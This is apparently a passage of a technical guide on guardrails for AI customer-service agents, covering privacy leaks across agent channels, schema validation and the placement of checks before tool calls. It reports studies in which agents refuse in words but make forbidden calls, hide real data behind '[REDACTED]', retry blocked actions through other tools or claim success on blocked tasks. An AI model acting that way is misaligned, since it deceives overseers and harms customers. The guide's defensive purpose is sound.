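El Yagoubi and colleagues used their AgentLeak benchmark to measure how often private data leaks through another channel when the final answer contains none. They wrote 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, and ran them on five models. In each task, the system had access to a set of private fields, typically 29, of which it needed about three. They counted a leak when a field outside the permitted few appeared in a channel.

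In each multi-agent run, a coordinating agent passed work to a second agent. The results cover 4,979 traces, which are records of individual runs.

| Channel | Traces with a leak |
|---|---:|
| Final answer | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 68.9% |

In 2,076 traces (41.7%), the final answer was clean but a message or the memory contained a leak. The paper sometimes describes this as 41.7% of violations, but it is a share of all traces. Among traces with at least one leak, the share is about 61%, so a company that checked only final answers would have passed most of them.

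Checking only the final answer can also make the riskier design look safer. On the same tasks, the final answer leaked in 43.2% of runs with a single agent and 27.2% with two agents. But counting leaks anywhere in the system, the two-agent design leaked in 68.9% of runs.

El Yagoubi and colleagues also count it as a leak when one agent gives another a field that the task doesn't require, even if both agents belong to the same company and no outsider sees the data. Such sharing may still conflict with the GDPR's rule that organisations should use no more personal data than they need. It also creates more copies that someone could steal or accidentally log.

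The leak rate also depends heavily on the test. In a smaller test of four popular agent frameworks, without any attacks, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs. The main test included attacks, but messages leaked in 69.3% of its attack-free runs too. The attacks therefore can't explain most of the gap, although El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute it to them. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old now. The finding that messages leak more often than final answers is firmer than the percentages, because it held for all five models and in all four fields.

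Filters worked only where developers installed them. In a separate set of attack-free tasks, a filter on the final answer cut leaks in that answer from 48% to 1%, while internal leaks stayed at 31%. El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a filter for messages and memory and tested it on 120 tasks. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the agents' task completion rate also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%. Some of the additional failures happened because an agent needed data that the filter had removed.

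The type of filter matters too, because agents often paraphrase. A message that says "the patient is being treated for diabetes" discloses a diagnosis without including its medical code. On 1,000 labelled texts, checks for planted markers and known formats caught 18% of leaks, and adding a language model as a judge raised this to 93%. The shop's pattern rules would catch an account number in a message between agents but miss "she has about £50,000 in savings".

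Tool arguments and logs deserve more attention than internal messages because they often go to other companies. In a smaller test with 100 tasks per model, agents sent unnecessary private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of tasks. Logs leaked even more often, and they are also hard to redact. Claude Opus 4.6 and Privacy Filter both scored lowest on logs in RedactionBench, at 0.44 and 0.23. Brynjólfsson and colleagues used only 17 log files, all synthetic, but the result is a good reason to test a log filter on the shop's own logs rather than assume that a filter chosen for emails will work.

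### Personal data in reasoning traces

Data from a customer's record can also reappear in an agent's reasoning. The agent may copy a telephone number there and then leave it out of the answer.

Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, gave six models invented personal details of 11 types and then asked for them. With plain questions, the models repeated the detail in 52.3% of tests on average. When the question included an instruction to reason step by step and list the steps, the average rose to 86.3%. In one extreme case, Llama 3.3 repeated an email address in 1% of tests with plain questions and in 100% with step-by-step ones.

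These figures are not estimates for ordinary conversations, because every question asked for the private detail outright. The step-by-step questions also used different wording, which may explain part of the increase. Ahrend and colleagues counted a private detail repeated in either the steps or the answer, so the results don't show how often it appeared only in the steps. They do show that asking a model to write out its working can make it much more likely to repeat private data.

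Ahrend and colleagues then tested five filters on the output. Their risk-weighted score combines precision and recall for each type of data. It weights medium-risk types, such as telephone numbers, three times as heavily as names, and card and social security numbers nine times as heavily as names.

| Filter | Recall | Risk-weighted score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pattern rules | 41% | 0.63 |
| Small trained classifier | 32% | 0.31 |
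| GLiNER2, a named-entity model | 56% | 0.84 |
| o4-mini as a judge | 49% | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus as a judge | 85% | 0.74 |

Claude Opus found the most data, but GLiNER2 had a higher risk-weighted score because it did better on the high-risk types. The weighting has a large effect. If a filter scores 0.5 on names and 1.0 on card numbers, its weighted score is (1 × 0.5 + 9 × 1.0) ÷ 10, or 0.95. If the two scores were swapped, it would be 0.55. Whether the shop should prefer GLiNER2 depends on whether it agrees that a card number matters nine times as much as a name.

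The pattern rules were unusually crude. For example, they looked for a plus sign to find telephone numbers, so they would miss 020 7946 0018. Better rules would probably have caught more.

No filter was best for every model. Claude Opus had a risk-weighted score above 0.99 on the output of Llama and Mixtral, but only 0.26 on DeepSeek-R1's, where pattern rules did best with 0.64. Ahrend and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning disguises the data, but they don't test this explanation. If the shop changes the model behind its agent, it should test its filter again.

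Customers rarely need to see how an agent decided on a £38 refund, so instead of filtering the agent's reasoning, the shop can simply leave it off the screen and out of its stored logs. The shop would then have less information for investigating mistakes, but it could keep a short record of each tool call for that purpose.

### Giving the agent less data

The most reliable way to keep a field out of every channel is to withhold it from the agent. In a typical AgentLeak task, the agents could access 29 private fields but needed three. If they had received only those three, the other 26 could not have appeared in an answer, a message, a tool argument or a log, even if every filter failed.

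To refund the broken kettle, the shop's agent needs the order's contents, the price and a way to email the customer. The software behind `lookup_customer` could return these, with `EMAIL_1` in place of the email address. It could use a schema of permitted fields to leave out the home address, telephone number and past orders. If another customer reports a missing parcel, the agent can request the delivery address through a separate tool that returns nothing else.

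The shop has to choose the fields carefully, because an agent with too little data can't do its job. When El Yagoubi and colleagues prevented agents from sharing any sensitive data in 50 trial tasks, the agents completed only 35% to 65% of the tasks. A sensible first step would be to find out which fields each of the most common requests uses and remove the rest.

The shop then needs a check wherever data crosses the trust boundary, which separates the people and systems allowed to have the data from everyone else. Replies, emails, calls to outside tools and logs sent to a monitoring company all cross it. A message to the fraud-checking agent crosses it if another company runs that agent, and a saved summary crosses it if a later run uses it to help a different customer. Each check needs its own list of permitted fields, because the courier and the payment company need different data.

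Limiting the fields doesn't remove details that customers write themselves. The head teacher mentioned her job, her town and the centenary in her message, and the agent copied them into the summary. In the agent's memory, the shop could replace free text with a few fixed fields, such as "kettle, arrived broken, replacement needed by 14 May". The next agent could still send the kettle on time, and a stranger who obtained the record would have only the date to identify her by.

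## Checking outputs and tool arguments against a schema

A call to the shop's refund tool must include the order, the amount, the currency and the reason for the refund. JSON Schema is a widely used language for specifying which fields and values a call may contain.

### A schema for refunds

A schema for `issue_refund` could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_number": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}$"},
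    "amount": {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 200},
    "currency": {"enum": ["GBP", "EUR"]},
    "reason": {"enum": ["arrived_broken", "wrong_item", "not_delivered", "other"]}
  },
  "required": ["order_number", "amount", "currency", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

An "object" is a set of named fields. The order number must be text of exactly four digits. `^` and `$` tie the pattern to the start and end of the text. Without them, JSON Schema accepts a match anywhere, so "4417 or maybe 4418" would pass. The amount must be a number above 0 and no higher than 200, and the currency and reason must come from the fixed lists under "enum" (short for enumeration).

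Ms Okafor's refund passes:

```json
{"order_number": "4417", "amount": 38, "currency": "GBP", "reason": "arrived_broken"}
```

The same call would fail with an amount of "thirty-eight" or 380, or with no currency. The last line of the schema, which forbids extra fields, is easy to forget because JSON Schema permits them by default. Without it, the model could add `"pay_to": "31926819"` and the call would still pass. If the payment software used that field, the money would go to another account.

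### Validating afterwards or constraining each token

With validation after generation, the model writes the whole call, then a program accepts or rejects it. This works with any model, but each rejection requires another attempt. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study*, a profile of a company that sells the alternative, points out that retries add cost and delay and may never succeed.

The alternative is constrained decoding, which applies the schema while the model writes. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, sets the probability of all the others to zero (this is called masking), and rescales the rest so that they add up to 100%. Suppose the model has written `"reason": "` and is about to choose the next token. The probabilities here are invented:

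| Next token | Model's probability | Can it start a listed reason? | Probability after masking |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| broken | 50% | No | 0% |
| arrived | 30% | Yes | 75% |
| damaged | 10% | No | 0% |
| wrong | 6% | Yes | 15% |
| not | 4% | Yes | 10% |

1. The permitted tokens have a combined probability of 40%. Dividing each by 0.40 gives the last column.
2. The model picks "arrived".
3. Only "_broken" can now continue a listed reason, so the software masks everything else.
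4. The value is complete, and the only permitted next token is the closing quotation mark.

The model would probably have written "broken" without the mask, and a validator would have rejected it. With the mask, it will probably write "arrived_broken", but it could still write "wrong_item". The mask helps even less with getting the order number right, because any four digits satisfy the pattern.

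The schema's list of reasons has to cover every case that can arise. If a kettle arrives intact but without its lid, and the schema has no "other" option, the mask forces the model to choose a false reason.

### How reliably software enforces a schema

Constrained decoding should guarantee a valid output, but only if the software supports every rule in the schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six constrained-decoding systems on a collection of 9,558 real schemas, leaving out the easiest and hardest groups. It recorded whether each system accepted a schema and whether the resulting output was valid. The table gives results for schemas that describe function calls, which are closest to the shop's, and for large schemas with 100 to 500 fields.

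| System | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid output | Large schemas: accepted | Large schemas: valid output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No constraint | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| Llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |

OpenAI's service rejected most of the large schemas, but its output was valid for every one it accepted. Guidance accepted many more, and its output was valid for 69% of those. A developer can simplify a rejected schema, but may not notice when the system accepts a schema and then fails to enforce it. Some of these failures were timeouts, particularly with Outlines.

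The first five rows come from a very small model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, so a stronger model would probably do better, especially without constraints. The OpenAI row comes from OpenAI's own model, so it isn't directly comparable. The software dates from 2024 and may have improved since.

Geng and colleagues also ran four of the systems on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories. XGrammar let through at least one invalid value in 38 categories, while Guidance did so in one. However, Guidance failed to process at least one schema in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar. The shop should therefore run an ordinary validator on the finished call even if it uses constrained decoding. It should also check that the validator rejects a few bad calls, such as one for £201 and one with a five-digit order number.

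Constraints can slow a model down or speed it up. On the function-call schemas, Guidance cut the median time per token from 15.4 to 6.4 milliseconds, partly because it fills in text that the schema fully determines, such as field names. Outlines doubled the time per token and needed about 3.5 seconds to prepare each schema.

### Valid, true and authorised

A call can be valid and still be wrong, because a schema answers only the first two of these questions:

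| Question | A call that fails | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Is it well formed? | The closing bracket is missing | A JSON parser |
| Are the values permitted? | The amount is 380 | The schema |
| Are the values true? | The amount is £83, but the kettle cost £38 | The order database, or sometimes a person |
| Is this caller authorised? | The order belongs to someone else | The sign-in record and the order database |

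Suppose Ms Okafor swaps two digits and asks for a refund on order 4471. The agent calls the tool with:

```json
{"order_number": "4471", "amount": 38, "currency": "GBP", "reason": "arrived_broken"}
```

Every field is valid, but order 4471 is for a £45 toaster that a Mr Lindqvist bought. If the tool sends refunds to the card used for the purchase, he receives £38 for a toaster that works. If the tool instead pays whoever asks, a fraudster in Ms Okafor's place who guessed the order number would receive his money.

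Before it pays, the software can stop this with four lookups:

1. Find order 4471 in the database, and reject the call if there is no such order.
2. Compare the customer on the order with the customer who is signed in. The order belongs to customer C377 and Ms Okafor is C102, so the software rejects the call here.
3. If the customers match, compare the currency and amount with what the customer paid, minus any earlier refunds. For order 4417, this would reject £83, and also a second refund of £38.
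4. Check that the order meets the shop's rules, such as the time limit for returns.

The signed-in customer's number must come from the shop's login system, because if the schema had a `customer_id` field, the model could fill in C377 and the comparison would succeed. In Pydantic's guardrails, a check can receive information about the current user separately from the tool's arguments, so it doesn't have to rely on anything the model wrote. If Ms Okafor hasn't signed in, the shop needs other proof, such as a code sent to the email address on the order.

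The second lookup compares two numbers, so it doesn't need a language model. Conductor's *Agent Guardrails*, a guide to checks in a system for running agents, warns developers not to replace fixed access rules with a language-model check. A model might accept a persuasive story about a shared household, but the comparison would still fail.

The shop can't use a database to confirm that the kettle arrived broken. It could ask for a photograph, send claims on expensive items to a person, or accept some false claims on cheap ones.

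### How often valid outputs contain wrong values

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured validity and correctness separately for 21 models. Each model received a text, a question and a schema, and had to return the answer as JSON. The main test had 5,000 records based on Wikipedia passages. People wrote the correct answers, with a language model as a second check. These are some of the results:

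| Model | Output fits the schema | Values correct | Every value in the record correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 48.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4% | 80.9% | 45.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8% | 69.3% | 37.6% |

GPT-5.4 almost always produced a valid record, but about half of its records contained at least one incorrect value. On 115 meeting transcripts, the best model got only 23.7% of values right. In one meeting about a new product, the target market was aged "15 to 35 years", but a model returned "25 to 35". No schema could catch this error, because both answers are plausible text.

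The strict scoring counts "United States" as wrong when the expected answer is "American", and counts correct items as wrong if they are in a different order. With partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4's score rises to 88.7%. Singh and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning where they could. Their company has a model in the ranking, but that wouldn't explain a gap that appears for all 21 models.

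Singh and colleagues enforced the schema with three models on the meeting transcripts, and the share of correct values changed little, by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. With enforcement, GPT-5.4's share of valid outputs fell from 86.9% to 80.8%. They don't explain the drop, but one possible cause is their 2,048-token limit, which could cut off long answers.

Larger schemas can make both problems worse. *ExtractBench* (2026) tests how well models extract data from PDFs. In one subject area, 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% passed the content test. On a financial schema with 369 fields, none of the leading models tested produced a valid output.

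A refund call has only four fields, and the agent copies most of them from a short message or a database record, so its error rate should be much lower. The shop can measure that rate by comparing a few hundred calls with the orders they refer to. It would learn almost nothing about wrong refunds from counting how many calls pass the schema check.

### What a schema leaves for moderation and redaction

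A schema can prevent some privacy leaks without detecting personal data. The refund schema has no field for a home address, so even if the agent has read Ms Okafor's address, it has nowhere to put it in a valid call. Similarly, the reason field accepts only four values, so the agent can't use it to insult a customer and the shop doesn't need to run a moderation classifier on it.

This protection ends when the schema includes free text. Suppose the shop's accountants ask for an explanation with each refund, and a developer adds an optional field:

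```json
"note": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 200}
```

The agent fills in the note with "Customer rang from 020 7946 0018 about a broken kettle." The note is text and has fewer than 200 characters, so it passes the schema check, and the payment company receives a telephone number that it doesn't need. An insult of the same length would pass too. The software therefore has to run redaction and moderation on the note before making the call. If the accountants mainly need to know whether the customer sent a photograph, a yes-or-no field would be safer and need neither filter.

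Structured data can also bypass a filter built for plain text. Pydantic's ready-made detectors read text, and by default they raise an error if the output is a structured object. A developer can avoid the error with a setting that skips these objects, but then nothing checks the text inside them. It's better to extract each free-text field and pass it to the detector separately. After redaction, the software should validate the whole call again, because Pydantic doesn't check that a replacement value still fits the schema.

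The detector also has to suit the data. In an example from Conductor's guide, a pattern for 16 digits stops an agent from emailing a card number. The pattern would miss an American Express number, which has 15 digits. Pydantic's card detector can catch these numbers because it accepts 13 to 19 digits, and it also applies the Luhn check.

### Whether format rules make answers worse

Researchers disagree about whether a model gives worse answers when it has to follow a format. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on school mathematics, joining the last letters of names, and keeping track of swapped objects. The models generally did worse as the format rules became stricter. But on classification tasks, they did about as well with enforced JSON as with free text, and sometimes better, perhaps because the format limited the possible answers.

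Part of the loss came from the order of the output. In the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON responses all put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer.

Kurt, who works for .txt, the company in the case study above, blamed the experiment in *Say What You Mean*. He found that one JSON prompt told the model to use "the tool" but never mentioned JSON or described the tool. With better prompts, structure brought small gains in his own runs on Llama 3 8B: from 77% to 78% in mathematics, 73% to 77% on last letters and 41% to 44% on swapped objects. The last-letter test has only 150 questions, so its four-point gain is about six questions. Castillo, in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, found the reply convincing for Llama 3 8B but still concluded that structure can do harm.

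Later studies separate two possible causes, the request for a format in the prompt and the mask that enforces it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer closed models lost little or nothing when asked for a format. However, one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59 points in mathematics when forced to write XML, though it had no such loss with JSON.

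Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that the mask itself does no harm if the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning stay the same. Their proof rests on the rescaling step. If *P* is the model's normal probability of writing the correct answer, and *Z*₁, *Z*₂ and so on are the total probabilities of the permitted tokens at each step:

probability with the mask = *P* ÷ (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × …)

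No *Z* can exceed 1, so the result can't be lower than *P*. In the refund example, suppose the model follows "arrived" with "_broken" 90% of the time without the mask. Then *P* is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, and the probability with the mask is 0.27 ÷ (0.40 × 0.90) = 0.75. The proof fails if the schema excludes the correct answer, as with the missing lid.

In experiments with the same prompt and format, Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding. Limits on the values helped most, with gains of up to 17.4%, partly because they revealed information about the answer, for example that the answer to a question about four names has exactly four letters.

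Different scoring may explain why Lee and colleagues found a small drop in performance and Nguyen and colleagues found none. Lee and colleagues tried to recover the answer from a badly formatted response, while Nguyen and colleagues marked the response wrong if their software couldn't extract an answer. The stricter rule is closer to the shop's situation, because its payment software can't use a malformed call.

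But the strict rule treats all wrong answers alike, which hides a risk. Geng and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that is about to write "89,000" in a field that allows only digits. The mask blocks the comma, and the model writes "890000" instead. Similarly, if a customer asks for €1,50 back, using a decimal comma, the mask could turn "1,50" into 150. Without the mask, the malformed amount would have failed validation, preventing any refund, but 150 fits the schema, so only a comparison with the price of the order can stop the refund.

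Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calls, and none of these puzzles resembles a call that issues a refund. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that for models with fewer than three billion parameters, a schema can take up a substantial part of the model's capacity, and that the main danger is a wrong answer in a valid format.

Letting the model reason before it starts the structured part is a sensible precaution. When Lee and colleagues had the open models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second request, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in two. This method roughly doubles the number of tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a method that adds only 5 to 20 tokens, in which the software turns on the mask only when the model is ready to give its answer. The shop shouldn't add a reasoning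 field to `issue_refund` for this purpose, because the payment company would receive whatever the model wrote there.

### Cut-off outputs, refusals and conversions

Even a service that enforces a schema can return output that doesn't fit it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, the output is guaranteed to match the schema only if the model doesn't refuse and the response isn't cut off.

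A response is cut off when it reaches its maximum length, and software that tries to repair it can turn an incomplete tool call into one that is valid but wrong. Suppose the amount is the last field and the output stops at `"amount": 3`. A repair tool adds the missing bracket, the call passes validation, and Ms Okafor receives £3 instead of £38. The software should check why the response ended and discard any incomplete call.

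OpenAI reports a refusal in a separate field. In its sample response, the reason for ending is "stop", as it would be for a normal answer, so software that looks only for cut-off responses would miss the refusal. With a model that the shop runs itself, the mask may leave no way to refuse, because "I'm sorry" isn't valid JSON, and the model then has to fill in the schema's fields. The schema for a final answer could include a status such as "cannot_complete", and the agent should always be allowed not to call a tool.

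Missing information causes a similar problem. If a customer gives no order number, the model may invent four digits to fill the required field. SubQ's vendor manual, *Structured outputs*, suggests telling the model what to enter when a value is missing, such as 0 for an amount. But 0 can be a real amount, so an explicit "unknown" is safer in a report. For a refund, the agent should ask the customer for the missing number before it calls the tool.

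Some validation software converts values to the required type without warning. Turning the text "38" into the number 38 is harmless, but "1.200", which many Europeans write for twelve hundred, becomes 1.2, and the schema's limit accepts 1.2 when it would have rejected 1,200. If the schema defined the order number as a number, "0417" could become 417. Strict validation avoids these errors by rejecting text where the schema requires a number.

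Conversion can also disable a filter. A check in Pydantic's system should return true to allow a value and false to block it. If the check returns a classifier's label instead, the label "unsafe" lets the value through, because Python treats any non-empty text as true. The current version warns about this mistake, and Pydantic plans to make it an error.

Conductor recommends retrying after a failure only when a new attempt could plausibly succeed, and limiting the number of attempts. If 10% of calls were malformed and the failures were independent, two retries would reduce the failure rate to 0.1%. These retries are safe only if the tool hasn't run yet.

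Retrying is a poor response to a call that fails an authorisation check or a spending limit. After an error showing that order 4471 belongs to someone else, the agent may try other numbers until it finds another of Ms Okafor's orders, perhaps for an item that isn't faulty. After an error showing that £300 is over the £200 limit, it may make two refunds of £150, each of which fits the schema. The software should apply the limit to the total refunded on an order, and pass calls that fail either check to a person.

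## Placing checks before tool actions take effect

Checking a refund against the order can prevent a wrong payment only if the check runs before the payment. A filter on the final answer usually runs too late to prevent it.

### A blocked answer after a completed refund

Suppose the shop has only one check, a personal-data filter that blocks any final answer containing an email address. Ms Okafor asks for her refund and a confirmation. The times are invented:

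| Time | What happens | Refund | Email | Ms Okafor's screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | She sends her request | Not paid | Not sent | "Working on it" |
| 10:00:03 | `lookup_customer` returns her record | Not paid | Not sent | "Working on it" |
| 10:00:05 | `issue_refund` runs | £38 paid | Not sent | "Working on it" |
| 10:00:08 | `send_email` runs | £38 paid | Sent | "Working on it" |
| 10:00:09 | The confirmation reaches her inbox | £38 paid | Delivered | "Working on it" |
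| 10:00:12 | The model writes that it has refunded £38 and emailed her, and repeats her address | £38 paid | Delivered | "Working on it" |
| 10:00:13 | The filter finds the address and blocks the answer | £38 paid | Delivered | "Something went wrong. Please try again." |

The filter worked as the shop configured it, but blocking changes only what appears on the screen. It has no effect on the payment company or the mail server.

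The error message is also misleading. Ms Okafor may try again, and she will receive another £38 unless the software compares the new request with earlier refunds. If the agent had refunded the wrong customer, the message would hide that too. A shop that counted blocked answers as prevented harm would include this run, even though the refund had already gone through.

The shop can reduce the confusion by keeping a record of completed tool calls. When the filter blocks a reply, the software checks the record and displays a fixed message, such as "We have refunded £38. We can't show the rest of this reply." The model doesn't write this message, so the blocked text can't appear in it.

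### Agents that refuse in words and act anyway

A model's final answer can hide an action it took, even when no filter blocks the answer. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether models that refuse a request in their reply also avoid carrying it out. They gave six models simulated tools in six fields, including finance, law and education. In each field, they gave the models seven requests that required forbidden tool calls, such as reading confidential records. Five of the seven used a known technique for manipulating models.

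Cartagena and Teixeira tested each request with three system prompts: a neutral one, one telling the model to check that it was authorised, and one encouraging it to use tools. They used fixed rules to identify attempted forbidden calls and text patterns to identify refusals in the model's final reply. The results cover 17,420 runs, including some with legitimate requests.

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral prompt | No forbidden call, safety prompt | Refusal plus forbidden call, neutral prompt | Refusal plus forbidden call, safety prompt |
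|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 21% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 4% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 4% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 8% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 7% | 4% |

Even with the safety prompt, models both refused and made a forbidden call in 219 runs (about 5%). This was most common when the prompt encouraged tool use. Under that prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs but had made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%), so its refusals did not show that the runs were safe. For Claude, 7.2% of refusals came in runs with a forbidden call.

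Some of these cases are less serious than they sound. Tool calls come before the final reply, so a model may have read a record, recognised the problem and then refused to reveal it. That late refusal still prevents some harm after a lookup, but after a refund the money has already gone. The simulated tools also had no logins or access controls, so the rates measure what models attempted, not what a well-protected system would have allowed.

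Comparisons between models also need to account for runs without tool calls, which automatically counted as making no forbidden call. With the neutral prompt, Claude used no tools in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its reply while putting the real social security numbers or passwords in its tool arguments, so a redaction filter on the final answer would have missed them.

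Cartagena and Teixeira also tested software that blocked forbidden calls before they ran. They detected no drop in the models' attempts, but could have missed one smaller than about 10 percentage points. Leaks of private data into the reply fell by 6 to 31 points with the neutral prompt. In one run, Claude identified the request as an attempt to manipulate it but still tried to read four secret credentials, reasoning that the access controls would decide whether the user had permission. The controls blocked the calls, which would otherwise have succeeded.

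### When the OpenAI Agents SDK runs its checks

A check's name may not make clear when it runs. According to the documentation for the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, the SDK's output checks cover only the last agent in a chain and run after that agent's tools have run.

Input checks, which examine the customer's request, run in parallel with the agent by default, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*. If the check takes two seconds and the agent calls `issue_refund` after one, the payment can go through before the request fails the check. Setting `runInParallel` to false makes the agent wait for the check. OpenAI's default reduces delay, but a shop whose agent can spend money should change it.

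A developer can attach one check that runs on the arguments before each tool call and another that runs on the result afterwards. Either check can return `rejectContent`, which sends the model a message in place of the tool's output, but only the first can stop the call. With a refund tool, the first check could therefore prevent the refund, while the second could only hide the payment company's confirmation from the model.

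Tool checks also don't cover every tool. OpenAI's *Tools* distinguishes tools that OpenAI hosts on its own servers from those that run in the developer's environment. The Japanese edition of the checks page, OpenAI's *ガードレール*, adds two exclusions to those in the English edition. Together they give this picture:

| Kind of tool | Examples | Do tool checks apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Function tools the developer defines with `tool()` | `issue_refund`, `send_email` | Yes |
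| Tools OpenAI hosts | Web search, file search, code interpreter | No |
| Built-in tools that run locally | `computerTool`, `shellTool`, `applyPatchTool` | No |
| Handoffs to another agent | Passing a case to the fraud-checking agent | Not to the handoff itself |
| Agents used as tools | An agent wrapped with `agent.asTool()` | No direct option at present |

Arcjet, which sells checks for agents, lists similar gaps in its own add-on for the SDK, including tools from MCP servers. Teams that use these tools should send a call that the check ought to block and see whether it runs.

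Built-in tools can let an agent bypass checks that otherwise work. If the shop gave its agent `shellTool` on a computer that also held the payment company's key, the agent could run a command that contacted the payment company directly, without triggering the checks on `issue_refund`. The shop should leave such tools out or run them where they can't reach anything important.

### The same check points in Strands

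AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* describes a similar arrangement for Strands, another toolkit for agents. Strands lets developers attach functions, called hooks, to particular moments in a run. In this arrangement, one hook checks the incoming request, another checks a tool's arguments, and a third checks the tool's result.

| Moment | OpenAI Agents SDK | Strands | Can it stop the refund? |
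|---|---|---|---|
| When the request arrives | Run the check alongside the agent, or make the agent wait | Run the check before the model | In OpenAI's SDK, reliably only if the agent waits |
| Before the tool runs | Skip the call, stop the run or wait for approval | Cancel or change the call, use another tool or wait for approval | Yes |
| After the tool runs | Replace the result or stop the run | Replace the result or run the tool again | No |

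When a hook cancels a call, the model receives the reason as the tool's result and can explain it in the final answer, according to AWS re:Post's *Using Strands hooks to deterministically control your agent*. But the shop can't assume the explanation is true. Cartagena and Teixeira describe early observations of models that retried blocked actions through other tools or reported success on blocked tasks. Before showing the answer, the software could check any claim about a refund against its record of completed calls.

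AWS's sample code is a useful starting point, but it wouldn't protect the shop's refunds by itself. Its hook checks only text arguments, so it would skip the refund amount, which is a number. If the shop's guardrail blocks email addresses, the hook would also cancel every call to `send_email`, because the recipient field contains one. Each tool therefore needs its own rules, and the sample lets developers choose which tools a hook applies to.

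The sample's check on results has a more serious fault. When it blocks a result, it returns an error message instead, even if the tool succeeded. Suppose the hook blocks the payment company's confirmation because it contains a card number. The model receives an error for a refund that went through, so it may call `issue_refund` again or tell Ms Okafor that the refund failed. A safer replacement would be "Refund completed, details withheld."

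Strands can also pause a call for a person's approval, but Strands Agents' *Interrupts* states that other tools running at the same time still execute unless they have a pause of their own. If the agent requests the refund and the confirmation email together, and only the refund needs approval, Ms Okafor could receive an email about a refund that a person then rejects. The shop should send the email only after the refund is complete. In the TypeScript version, a hook can also cancel a whole batch of calls before any run, according to Strands Agents.

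A developer can put the pause inside the tool instead, but Strands reruns the function once the answer arrives. Any code before the pause may run twice, so the pause has to come before the payment.

Anthropic's agent toolkit also has hooks that can block a dangerous operation or require approval before it runs. Putting the check before the call matters more than which of these toolkits the developer chooses.

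### Argument checks, limits, dry runs and approval

Argument checks, such as the schema and database comparisons, come first because they are fast and return the same result every time. But some mistakes depend on the order of events, so checking also requires a record of the run.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system of such rules and tests it on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. A language-model judge found a policy violation in 9.7% of runs without the rules. The system stopped 411 calls because a required earlier step was missing. Most of these were attempts to act before confirming the customer's identity or reading the relevant record. Two of the stricter rules accounted for 164 of the blocked calls, so a looser set would have let many through. The shop could require a successful sign-in and an order lookup before any refund.

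Permission limits restrict what a tool can do even when every other check fails. The shop could give the agent's software a payment key that can refund up to £2,000 a day for past purchases but can't pay new accounts. This caps the shop's daily loss if the agent has a fault. These limits work best in the payment company's system, where the agent can't change them. OpenAI recommends similar independent limits on files, networks and identities for agents that do authorised cybersecurity work.

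A dry run reports what a call would do without doing it. For `issue_refund`, it could return "£38 to the card used by customer C102 for order 4417". This is useful because the arguments don't always show the effect. A call with order number 4471 looks ordinary, but the dry run would show that the money would go to Mr Lindqvist. The real call must use the same arguments as the dry run, and the software should repeat its checks immediately before paying, since a colleague may have refunded the order in the meantime.

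The shop also has to test that a dry run or a lookup leaves everything unchanged. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, point out that a database command beginning with SELECT, which normally only reads data, can still have side effects through the functions it calls. Their own review process also misclassified a browser search tool as read-only because it missed an option that writes the results to a file.

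Human approval suits decisions that software can't settle by comparing records. OpenAI's toolkit lets the shop store the paused run while it waits for a decision. OpenAI's short example approves every pending call automatically, so a developer who copies it must replace the automatic approval with a person's decision.

The reviewer needs the exact action and enough context to judge it. "Approve refund?" is too vague, and the full transcript may take several minutes to read. A better request would give the amount, the item, the customer's complaint, any photograph and any earlier refunds. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends refusing the action if the review times out or becomes unavailable. The same rule makes sense for payments, because delaying a refund until morning is usually better than issuing it without review.

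### Language models as guards on tool calls

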